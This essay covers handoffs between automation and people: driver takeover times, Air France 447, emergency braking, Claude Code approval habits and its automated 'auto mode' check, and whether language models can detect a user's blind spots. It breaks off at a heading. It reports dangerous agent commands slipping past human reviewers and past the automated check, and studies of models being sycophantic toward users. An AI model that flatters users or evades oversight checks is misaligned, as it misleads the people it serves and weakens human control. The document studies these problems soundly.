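Suppose a car is travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second, when it detects a stationary lorry 200 metres ahead and alerts the driver. At that speed it will reach the lorry in 6.7 seconds. If hard braking slows the car by 6 metres per second every second, the braking distance is

30² / (2 × 6) = 75 metres.

The driver can therefore use up at most 125 metres before she brakes, which gives her 4.2 seconds.

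| She starts braking after | Distance already covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 seconds | 81 m | Stops 44 m before the lorry |
| 4.2 seconds | 125 m | Stops just in time |
| 5 seconds | 150 m | Hits the lorry at 62 km/h |
| 7 seconds | – | Hits the lorry at 108 km/h before braking |

Braking less than a second late leads to a serious crash because a car loses most of its speed in the last part of its braking distance. Driving faster also leaves the driver less time, because the car covers the 200 metres sooner and needs more distance to stop. At 130 km/h it needs 109 metres, so the driver has only 2.5 seconds to start braking.

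### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time was measured from the alert, or from the event that called for a response, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, which would be quick enough at 108 km/h but slightly too slow at 130 km/h.

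An average takeover time can hide the drivers who crash. If 95 out of 100 drivers take 2.5 seconds and the other five take 7, the average is only about 2.7 seconds, but five cars hit the lorry at full speed. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, likewise say that collisions in the pooled studies are outliers in the distribution of takeover times.

Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies and conditions. Conditions with longer averages also tended to have more variation between drivers (a correlation of 0.82), so anything that slows the typical driver probably slows the slowest drivers by more.

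Comparisons within the same study suggest some causes of slow takeovers. Drivers took 1.33 seconds longer to take over when holding a device such as a phone. They were about 1.4 seconds faster when the alert included a sound or vibration than when it was only visual, although few studies tested this. They were also one second faster on their second takeover than on their first. Someone whose car has driven itself without trouble for six months has had no such practice, so studies that average over repeated takeovers may make drivers look readier than they are.

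Drivers also took 1.35 seconds longer when they had more time available. The slowest group, at 19.79 seconds, had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry. Long takeover times are therefore partly the drivers' choice and don't show how fast they could have reacted in an emergency. Almost all the studies used simulators, where a late reaction can't cause a real crash.

Earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues summarise tried to derive a safe warning time from such results. One concluded that less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and another that 10 seconds seems adequate.

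### What the rules require

Current rules depend on who is driving while the system is on. UN Regulation 171 covers systems that assist a driver, who remains responsible throughout. Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping. According to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, these systems perform the driving task instead of the driver on motorway-type roads. According to *ALKS*, a page from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, the regulation at first allowed this only up to 60 km/h in a single lane. It now allows speeds up to 130 km/h and lane changes.

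Regulation 157 requires the car, not the driver, to deal with failures and with emergencies such as the lorry while the system is on. When the car needs her to take over, for example because the motorway is ending, it must alert her and switch off any film or game on its built-in displays. If she doesn't respond, it must bring itself to a stop, normally after giving her at least 10 seconds. She can override the system at any time.

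These requirements protect a driver who is slow to respond, but not one whose car fails to recognise the danger. Stopping can also be hazardous on a fast road. A fully automated car doesn't need to wake up a driver. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for such systems in June 2026.

### Air France 447

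A person can also take over quickly and do the wrong thing. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, reconstructs the handoff from the flight recorders.

The aircraft was cruising at night with the autopilot on. The captain had just gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected.

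| Time since disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The co-pilot on the right says "I have the controls" and soon raises the nose |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| About 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 46 seconds | A continuous stall warning begins, and the pilot flying keeps raising the nose |
| About 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
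| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the remedy is to lower the nose. Neither co-pilot mentioned the stall warning, and the crew never identified the stall.

The alert failed because it didn't explain the problem. The crew knew that the autopilot was off, but no message stated that the speed readings disagreed. One message gave a maximum speed but none gave a minimum, which may have led the crew to think the danger was flying too fast. Another alarm sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds, and the BEA thinks the crew may not have registered the stall warning amid the noise.

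The pilot first reacted within seconds, so he would have scored well in a study of takeover times. But doing less would have been safer. In the mode the aircraft had switched to, he still had to keep the wings level, but the aircraft would have stayed practically level without any input to raise or lower the nose. That mode also removed the automatic protection against stalling, so the aircraft he took over behaved differently from the one he usually flew.

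The stall warning then became misleading. The computers treated the measured angle of the airflow as invalid when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, which silenced the warning while the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he seems to have responded by raising the nose, which stopped the warning.

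The co-pilots also failed to confirm who had control. Shortly before the captain returned, the other co-pilot took over the controls, and the first took them back almost immediately without saying so. The captain could not tell what had happened in the previous minute and a half, and he had little chance to ask because of the stress in the cockpit.

The investigators could only hypothesize about why the pilot kept raising the nose, because the recorders captured actions and speech but not thoughts. Their hypotheses include surprise, overload and a belief that the aircraft was going too fast. Other crews had also lost their speed readings at cruising height. They hadn't applied the official procedure either, and nearly all who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant, but none of these known incidents involved a large departure from the flight path. The same handoff therefore usually ended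 safely, which made its weaknesses easy to overlook.

### When the machine takes over

Control can also pass from a person to a machine that is already monitoring the road, as in automatic emergency braking. In *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (2017), Jessica Cicchino of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared the crash records of cars with and without these systems. Cars that only warned the driver had 27% fewer crashes into the vehicle in front, and cars that could also brake had 50% fewer. A warning works only if the driver notices it, understands it and acts in time, whereas automatic braking doesn't depend on the driver's response. The comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment because people who choose cars with safety equipment may also drive differently.

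Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they become disoriented or lose consciousness in a tight turn. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on US Air Force F-16s continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots since 2014.

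Both systems work where the machine has a large advantage. It needs no time to regain awareness, because its sensors and predictions are already running. It only has to predict whether there will be a collision in the next few seconds, and one manoeuvre is nearly always right. An unconscious pilot can't do better, and a conscious one gets control back within seconds, with the aircraft in a safer position.

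False activations are the main drawback. Suppose a car meets one real emergency in ten years, but 50,000 harmless situations a year look slightly like one, such as a car parked on a bend. If the system reacts wrongly to one in 10,000 of these, it will brake needlessly 50 times for every real emergency. Each time, the car behind may hit it, and the driver may switch the system off. In 2024 NHTSA upgraded an investigation into unexpected braking in about three million Hondas after reports of crashes and injuries.

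Designers can reduce false activations by making the system wait until a collision is almost certain, but braking that late may only soften the impact. The designers of the F-16 system ranked avoiding collisions third among their priorities, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. Pilots who fly low on purpose would otherwise have had good reason to turn it off.

Mistaken activations are much worse when the action is irreversible. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. Breaking Defense reports that much of the software came from a system for intercepting nuclear missiles in the upper atmosphere, where almost anything on the radar would be hostile. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, but the software was still biased towards shooting.

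After the first of these incidents, the Army put the launchers on standby but left the fire-control computer in automatic mode. When a false missile warning appeared, an officer ordered his crew to "bring your launchers to ready". He meant that they should prepare to fire, and didn't know that his order would give the computer control. Making the launchers ready reconnected them to the computer, which fired.

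Igor Cherepinsky, who led work on automated helicopters at Sikorsky, told Breaking Defense that automation should stay on even when a person is flying. It could then monitor the pilot, offer to take over some tasks, and return only those the pilot is ready for. An Airbus designed this way might have kept its stall protection, if that protection could work without the missing speed readings.

### Agents that stop to ask

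An AI agent that writes code can usually wait for an answer, so a slow reply seldom causes a crash. The difficult steps are the trigger, where the agent has to stop at the right moment, and regaining awareness, where the person has to catch up with what the agent has done.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Half of the agent's turns, measured from when it starts work to when it stops, lasted less than about 45 seconds. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Someone who returns after 45 minutes may have to understand hundreds of actions before she can answer even a simple question.

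On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%). Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

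An agent that asks more often on hard tasks has some sense of when it needs help. But it might still ask about trivial choices and make serious ones without asking, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. The company also had Claude classify the reasons it stopped, and privacy rules prevented researchers from checking the conversations directly.

Testing whether agents ask questions at the right time requires tasks where it's known whether a question was necessary. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) created such tasks in *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* by removing details from descriptions of software faults. Agents did considerably better when they could question a simulated user who knew the missing details. But they struggled to distinguish incomplete requests from complete ones, so they often couldn't tell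 when to ask. The agents used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at this.

### How approval habits change

New users of Claude Code, with fewer than 50 sessions, let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions. Users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40% of sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

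Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That may be right, but the higher interruption rate is weak evidence that people are paying attention. Someone who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, which may not count as an interruption, while someone who lets the agent run can stop it only by interrupting. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been unusual from the start.

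There is better evidence about what happens when people do approve each step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission. Most requests are probably harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. But users rejected 39% of the whole plans Claude presented. People seem more willing to think about one substantial decision than about many small ones, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

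The company had a research firm test whether 1,053 paid professional testers would notice dangerous requests. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The company ran the same commands through "auto mode", an automated check that blocks risky actions. The published figures show these four outcomes.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
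|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

People caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automated check caught 89%. Human refusals could have improved on the automated check in only 6 of 1,053 cases, so adding them in exactly those cases would have raised its score by just 0.6 points. People's catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

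The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose by approving commands, so they may have been less careful than people protecting their own files. Because every command in the table was dangerous, the test can't show how often either side would block a harmless one. Anthropic was also arguing for a change to its own product, and in August 2026 it made auto mode the default for most Claude Code subscribers.

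In a response also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, software developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but notes that the automated check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He wants independent confirmation of the company's claims about attacks hidden in web pages and files. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which would make the user's attention less critical.

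In auto mode, Claude Code hands control back to the user if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The user then has to start judging individual commands just when the agent has run into trouble, perhaps after hours of not looking at any.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list everything a flexible agent might do, so testing before release can't cover every failure and people have to supervise the agent while it works. But they say the agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than a person can read them, so users start approving without looking, or rely on shortcuts such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan says.

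In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating a task deprives operators of the practice they need, and they then have to step in only when something unusual has gone wrong. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

The paper adds that this could also affect the agents. Developers use people's approval as a sign that an agent has done well. If tired users approve whatever output is confident and easy to skim, training on their approvals will produce more output like it and make the next round of oversight harder. The paper presents this loop as a possibility and does not measure it in a real system.

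One of the three objections the paper also answers is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Claude Code's experienced users have clearly adapted in some way, but the usage data don't show whether they now catch more of the errors that matter.

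According to the paper, better explanations and records would help but not solve the problem, because a tired person still has to read them. The paper also argues that nobody has yet shown that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, as some expect, and that training on people's preferences could feed the same loop.

The approval experiment suggests a fourth reply, which is to take routine approvals away from people altogether. This fits some of the paper's proposals, such as running automated checks before human review and reviewing related actions as a batch. It would relieve people of the task they do worst, but it would also give them less practice at judging commands, which is the problem Bainbridge described.

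One proposal is for organisations to detect that decline by planting known errors in an agent's output and checking whether reviewers catch them. A reviewer who misses several could take a break or retrain before a real error appears. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results for other purposes.

### Evidence of lost skill

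Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite is about effort during a task. For example, one study found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. People can use less effort with a tool and still keep their skill, so researchers have to test them without the tool to measure whether they have lost any.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the video during a colonoscopy. Doctors there still did some examinations without the AI, and the researchers compared these with examinations from before it arrived. They counted how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

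| Examinations | Number | Share that found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the drop. They may have come to rely on the highlighting and searched less actively when it was missing.

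But the study was observational, so other things may have changed at the same time. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it before, and a loss of unaided skill alone is unlikely to explain that. The study covered only three months after the change, so it can't show whether the decline would continue or how quickly practice would reverse it. A stronger test would randomly assign some doctors to use AI and others to work without it, then compare how well both groups perform unaided.

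People may also lack a skill because automation meant they never had to learn it. The BEA found that the Air France co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, where the autopilot normally flies. It recommended regular exercises in recovering from a stall, including at cruising altitude. Mitchell and colleagues likewise recommend that people who oversee agents should regularly do the underlying work themselves.

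Practice has to resemble the real handoff. All three Air France pilots had practiced handling unreliable speed readings in a simulator during the training season before the accident. But they knew what was coming, and the exercise had none of the error messages that filled the screen during the actual flight.

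## Can current language models detect a person's deep blind spots?

A reviewer who has gradually stopped checking an agent's work may believe she still checks it. Planting errors in the work can expose the lapse, but only if somebody already suspects it. Deep blind spots, which people don't see in themselves even when they look, are harder to find because perhaps nobody knows what to test for. Many people now tell language models about their work, plans and quarrels for months or years, so a model might detect a pattern that its user has missed.

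### A slip and a pattern

Suppose Nina tells a chatbot that her manager ignored her email because he dislikes her, and that she knows he dislikes her because he ignored her email. A model can point out this circular reasoning from that one message. The error is only a slip, because Nina would probably see it herself if she reread the message.

Now suppose Nina has left three jobs, each time because, she says, a manager "turned against her". In each job she hid problems until they were serious, and the manager stopped trusting her. When friends ask what went wrong, she thinks hard and concludes that the managers were at fault. Each of her messages may be logical, and the pattern shows only across years of them. This is a deep blind spot, and a model needs five things to detect it.

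| Requirement | In Nina's case | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A trace | Her messages mention problems that she kept to herself | She never mentions them |
| A correct inference | The model connects her silence with the managers' loss of trust | It concludes that she lacks confidence |
| A specific finding | The description fits Nina better than it fits most employees | It tells her that she sometimes avoids difficult conversations |
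| Readiness to say it | The model tells her, although she won't like it | It sympathises with her about the managers |
| A way to check | Dated work records show when she reported each problem | Only her own reaction is available |

A model can do well on several of these requirements and still fail. Suppose it has a 70% chance of meeting each of the first four, given that it has met the earlier ones. It will then name the blind spot in 0.7⁴, or 24%, of cases. Without a way to check, nobody can tell those cases from the ones where it names something false.

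### What friends can see

Other people sometimes know things about us that we don't. For *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), the psychologist Simine Vazire had 165 people rate their own personalities and collected ratings of each from four friends and up to four strangers. The participants also took an IQ test, joined a leaderless group discussion, and gave a speech to a stern experimenter about what they liked and disliked about their bodies, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010). Vazire could then compare the ratings with how people performed. To measure anxiety, coders watched videos for signs such as nervous hand movements.

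Vazire reports in the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010) that people judged their own anxiety and self-esteem more accurately than their friends did. Friends were more accurate about intelligence and creativity, and the two were about equally accurate on talkativeness and assertiveness.

Vazire writes for the Association for Psychological Science that some people overestimated themselves on desirable traits and others underestimated themselves, so their self-views had almost no relationship to reality. Simple vanity doesn't explain errors in both directions. Friends were often too generous, but they still rated the smartest people higher than the less smart, just as someone who adds ten points to everybody's IQ still ranks them correctly.

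These results are averages over many people, so they don't identify anyone's particular blind spot. They do show that people's behaviour can reveal things they misjudge about themselves. But the friends in Vazire's study had spent time with the people they rated, while a chatbot mostly knows what its user types. In *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, Vazire and Mehl compared people's ratings of themselves, and ratings by those close to them, with their daily life, using a recorder that switched itself on at intervals for four days. People were better at judging how much they argued, and those close to them were better at judging how often they went to class. A chatbot would know about missed classes only if the user mentioned them.

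Vazire and Carlson suggest that some blind spots come from a lack of information and others from motivated distortion. A model with the right records could help with the first kind. For example, if someone doesn't know that she interrupts people, a model could count the interruptions in transcripts of her meetings. But if she would rather not know, that may affect which transcripts she provides.

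### What models can infer from text

Researchers have tested whether models can estimate personality from what people write, usually on the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They normally compare the estimates with questionnaires in which people rate themselves. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which the models' estimates correlated with these self-ratings at about 0.25 to 0.40. At 0.40, the estimates account for 16% of the variation in self-ratings.

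Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate the personality traits of 1,214 Italian Facebook users from two years of their posts. Depending on the trait, the two models' estimates correlated at 0.58 to 0.83 with each other, but their combined estimates correlated at only 0.18 to 0.31 with the users' self-ratings. The self-ratings are noisy because the questionnaire had just two questions per trait, and this lowers their correlations with the models' estimates. Even so, the models' agreement with each other is weak evidence that they were right, since they read the same posts and may have learned the same stereotypes about people who post that way.

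Models do better with richer material. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of daily video diaries and of people saying whatever came to mind. Seven models scored the transcripts, and the average of their scores matched people's self-ratings best. That match was at least as close as the agreement earlier research found between people's self-ratings and ratings by those who know them. The scores also helped predict daily behaviour and mental health.

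The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* says that AI may understand you better than your close family and friends do, but later says that the study of more than 160 people did not compare the models' judgements with those of friends or family.

*Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* reports a similar result for symptoms of mental illness. The models' ratings correlated with self-reports at 0.42 on average, compared with 0.43 to 0.45 for ratings by other people in earlier research.

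Models can also recognise writers by traces that the writers themselves probably don't notice. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper reports that Claude Opus 4.7 identified her from a 125-word extract of an unpublished political column. It also identified her from a school progress report, a film review and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. In *claude knows who you are*, a repeat of her test on the forum LessWrong, the model recognised another writer from part of a post but not from a much shorter extract.

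In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested identification on a larger scale. They took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their accounts to their real names, and removed the direct identifiers from their profiles. An AI agent correctly identified 226 of them, and 90% of the names it gave were right. These users had made no effort to stay anonymous, so people who do would be harder to identify. A skilled human investigator would also recognise the clues, so the result mainly shows that models can do this work cheaply.

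Unlike a search for blind spots, the authorship tests have a known right answer. Without one, Piper might have judged the model by its explanations, which were often nonsense. For instance, Claude claimed that supporters of effective altruism famously love the film she had reviewed. A model that names a blind spot could likewise be right for reasons it cannot report, or give a persuasive reason for a wrong answer.

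When Piper tried passages by friends with little public writing, Claude couldn't name the writers, but it sometimes named other members of their social circle, apparently because it recognised how the group writes. A model looking for Nina's blind spot could make a similar mistake and describe a habit common among people in her profession.

A language model might not detect when it has too little text to judge a person. In *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, Piastra and Catellani (2025) asked the model for a confidence score with each estimate and found that it was poor at recognising when a text was unsuitable or unrepresentative. 360info describes the same weakness, reporting high confidence in estimates based on very little text.

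### Why inferring a trait is not enough

Suppose Omar rates his own patience as 6 out of 7, but his behaviour over several months would justify a 2. Model A estimates 6 from his messages, and Model B estimates 2. A study that scores models against self-ratings will count Model A as right and Model B as wrong, although only Model B has found something Omar doesn't know.

A blind spot about a trait is a gap between two quantities:

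gap = how the person behaves − how the person thinks they behave.

To detect blind spots, a model has to predict this gap. A model that reproduced everyone's self-image perfectly would have a correlation of 1 with the questionnaires but never find a blind spot. A low correlation doesn't show that a model has found any either, because most of the differences between its answers and people's may be the model's errors.

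Marengo and colleagues' results illustrate the problem. Both models rated the Facebook users as less agreeable and less conscientious than the users rated themselves. The users may have rated themselves too favourably, people may be more irritable on Facebook than elsewhere, or the models' ratings may be too low. Telling which explanation is right would require a measure of behaviour like Vazire's.

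Wright and colleagues' predictions of behaviour and mental health are more relevant because they go beyond the self-ratings. But a model could make them just by picking up what people already know about themselves. If an anxious person talks about her worries, a model can reasonably predict that she will be anxious next week, and so can she. According to the University of Michigan, researchers don't yet know whether AI could predict major outcomes in relationships, health or work better than self-reports do.

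Even a correct trait estimate is often too general to reveal a blind spot. Nina could learn that she scores high on neuroticism and still not know that she hides problems from managers. Many people with the same score don't hide them.

### Finding biased reasoning in a text

Biases that show up in a single text should be easier to detect, and some studies report very high accuracy. In *Cognitive Bias Detection Using Advanced Prompt Engineering*, Lemieux, Behr and colleagues (2025) gave Mixtral, a mid-sized open model, detailed instructions for finding six problems, including circular reasoning, confirmation bias and hidden assumptions. The texts included social media posts, politicians' speeches and academic papers. In the first phase, annotators judged the model wrong on 60 of 4,321 texts (1.4%). Error rates ranged from zero for circular reasoning to 3.9% for false causality.

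The annotators saw the model's answer while they decided whether it was right, which may have swayed them. In the second phase, the model made only three errors in more than 2,000 judgements, but most of the texts had no bias. If 90 of 100 texts are unbiased, a program that always answers "no bias" is right 90 times and finds nothing. The published results don't separate missed biases from false alarms, so they don't show how many real biases the model found. Two models with simpler instructions did much worse, which suggests that the detailed instructions helped.

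In *BAIT*, Fettach and De Bie (2026) avoided the first of these problems by having two trained annotators mark "triggers" in 50 news articles before giving them to any model. Triggers are passages likely to set off one of nine biases in a reader. For example, a writer may cite an expert's credentials in place of evidence, or repeat a claim until it seems true. A third annotator settled disagreements. The researchers then tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6.

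The scores combine hits, false alarms and misses in one number:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

If there are 100 real triggers and a model marks 100 passages and gets 22 right, it has 78 false alarms and 78 misses. Its F1 is 44/200, or 0.22.

| Task | Models, with ten worked examples | One annotator against the other |
|---|---|---|
| Which biases does the article trigger? (F1) | 0.64 to 0.69 | 0.75 |
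| Which passages trigger them? (F1) | 0.17 to 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Articles with exactly the right set of biases | 5% to 13% | 36% |

The models came close to the annotators at recognising which biases an article might trigger, but they were much worse at finding the passages that might trigger them. They seem to have relied on superficial cues. On average, they flagged undue deference to authority in 30 articles, compared with 19 in the answer key, and most of the extra passages they marked just contained something like a named expert or institution. In one article, all six models marked a sentence that cited a public health agency as the source of a fact, which is ordinary journalism.

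The models had only a one-line definition of each bias, while the annotators had a full codebook, so better instructions might narrow the gap. The annotators also disagreed with each other a good deal.

This benchmark covers how a text could mislead its readers, not how its author reasons. It is still relevant because Fettach and De Bie had to leave out any bias that doesn't show in the wording. They excluded confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, because it depends on what a particular reader believes. Deep blind spots are also hard to detect from wording alone. "My manager turned against me" may be a distortion when Nina writes it but accurate when somebody else does.

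### Asking a chatbot for your blind spots

Some chatbots can now draw on past conversations, and users have started asking them to list their blind spots. Westfall, in *What Are My Blind Spots?*, did this with ChatGPT after months of using it for teaching, writing and programming. It gave him five:

- refining things too much before testing them
- taking on too much alone
- putting clarity ahead of creativity
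- moving faster than the people around him
- understating his own influence.

Westfall found the list more insightful than he had expected, but wrote that he wasn't "completely unaware" of the items. He knew about these tendencies but sometimes forgot them in the moment. By that account, the items are useful reminders, and none is clearly a deep blind spot.

A second user, a consultant and writer, published ChatGPT's answer to nearly the same question and judged it entirely accurate. His list also has five items, including that he polishes his work when he could be testing ideas sooner and that he doesn't claim the authority he has earned. Both closely match items on Westfall's list. The two men may share these habits, since both write a lot in public and do similar work. But the model may give much the same list to anyone who asks careful questions about professional projects. Many of the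 items are also faults that a candidate might admit to in a job interview.

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), the psychologist Bertram Forer showed why such a list can feel accurate. He gave 39 students a personality test and, a week later, returned the same written sketch to each of them. He had taken it largely from an astrology book, and it included statements such as that they had a lot of unused ability and that they were sometimes outgoing and sometimes reserved. When the students rated how well the sketch captured their personality, the average was about 4.3 out of 5.

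A statement such as "you put off difficult conversations" fits most people, and a reader can easily remember an occasion that matches. Suppose it is true of 80% of employees. A chatbot that says it to every employee will be right four times out of five without reading anything they have written. Their agreement therefore can't show that the chatbot has learned anything about them.

Users could easily test for this. Nina could mix the list that a chatbot wrote for her with four that it wrote for people in similar jobs, remove any mention of particular projects, and ask a close colleague to pick out hers. If she and several other users each try this with several colleagues, and the colleagues are right no more than one time in five, as they would be by guessing, the lists are as generic as horoscopes. A better result would show that the lists are specific, but not that they contain anything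 the users didn't know.

### Will the model say it?

A model that finds something unwelcome also has to tell the user. Sycophancy, the tendency to side with users regardless of the merits, makes this less likely. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants who received sycophantic replies about a conflict became more convinced that they were in the right and rated those replies as better.

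Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, measured the bias without having to decide who was right. They wrote 60 disputes, such as one between flatmates about washing up, with an account from each side. The model always saw both accounts, one labelled "my side" and the other "their side", and had to choose which side to favour. The researchers then swapped the labels to see whether the model would still favour the same person, as a fair judge would.

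With GPT-4.1, swapping the labels changed the log odds by 9.34 on average, enough to turn odds of about 100 to 1 against one flatmate into about 100 to 1 in favour just because that flatmate is now the user. GPT-4.1 still sided against the user in a minority of the disputes. The shift was larger for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Neither model is current, and newer ones may do better.

Telling the models to ignore which side was the user's did not remove the bias. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic, it became significantly biased against the user. People who ask a chatbot to be brutally honest may therefore get harsher answers that are no more accurate. And if someone asks for five blind spots, a model that follows instructions will list five, even if the person has fewer.

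The researchers had more success with self-blinding, in which the model consults a fresh copy of itself that doesn't know who the user is. The copy sees the two accounts attributed to, say, "Person D" and "Person Q". The first model usually followed the copy's verdict, and the bias shrank considerably. But GPT-4.1 followed 83% of the verdicts that favoured the user and only 76% of those that didn't. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. However, the label "my side" was still in the conversation, so it could have influenced the final choice without the model being aware of it. The models also rarely consulted a copy unprompted in these disputes, and often left out necessary information when they did.

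Self-blinding would help Nina less than it helped in this experiment, where the model always got both sides of the story. A fresh copy could read about "Employee A" and "Manager B" and have no reason to please either, but it would still have only Nina's version of events.

The way a person phrases a question can also distort the answer, even without flattery. In *Investigating the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Prompts*, Sun and Kok (2024) took questions with known answers and added a sentence expressing a bias, such as a belief that one option was correct. Accuracy fell for all four models they tested, including GPT-4. These models are now old, but the risk is serious for detecting blind spots because the question can already contain the blind spot, as when Nina asks why managers keep turning against her.

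### Could a model do better than a friend?

A model has some advantages over a friend or colleague. A friend may see Nina once a month and forget most of what she says about work, while a model with access to her records could compare hundreds of conversations, more than a friend would have the patience for. It could also draw on wide knowledge of how such patterns usually look. And a model can tell her an unpleasant truth without risking a friendship, as a friend would, or an awkward year in the same office, as a colleague would.

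These advantages should matter most where the records contain facts. Suppose Nina has told a chatbot 20 times how long a piece of work would take, and later mentioned when she finished. The model could calculate that she took on average 60% longer than she expected, and that the overrun had not shrunk in recent months. She may believe that she has become realistic about deadlines. A friend would be unlikely to keep track, and Nina could check the result against her own messages. This is probably the kind of deep blind spot that current models are best placed to find, though a spreadsheet could do much of the calculation once somebody had thought of the question.

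Most blind spots about relationships and motives are harder to detect, because the user provides nearly all the evidence. For example, a user named Nina describes a meeting in which her manager was rude, but leaves out that he asked twice in one week whether anything was wrong. She omits his questions because she doesn't think they were important, not because she wants to mislead the model. A longer record doesn't correct this, because she may leave out the same thing in every conversation.

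The model may also share her assumptions. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models for eight human biases, including confirmation bias and framing, and found behaviour consistent with them in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. A model with a bias can still notice it in others, as people often do. But if Nina and the model both assume that a good employee solves problems alone, neither will look for a reason for her silence.

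Developers can't easily train this weakness away, because they have no set of correctly labelled blind spots to train on. User approval is a particularly bad substitute for correct labels. By definition, people don't recognise their deep blind spots, so they will tend to reject true findings and approve of pleasant or familiar ones. Training on their ratings would push a model towards lists like the one Forer gave his students.

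### An experiment on overlooked insights

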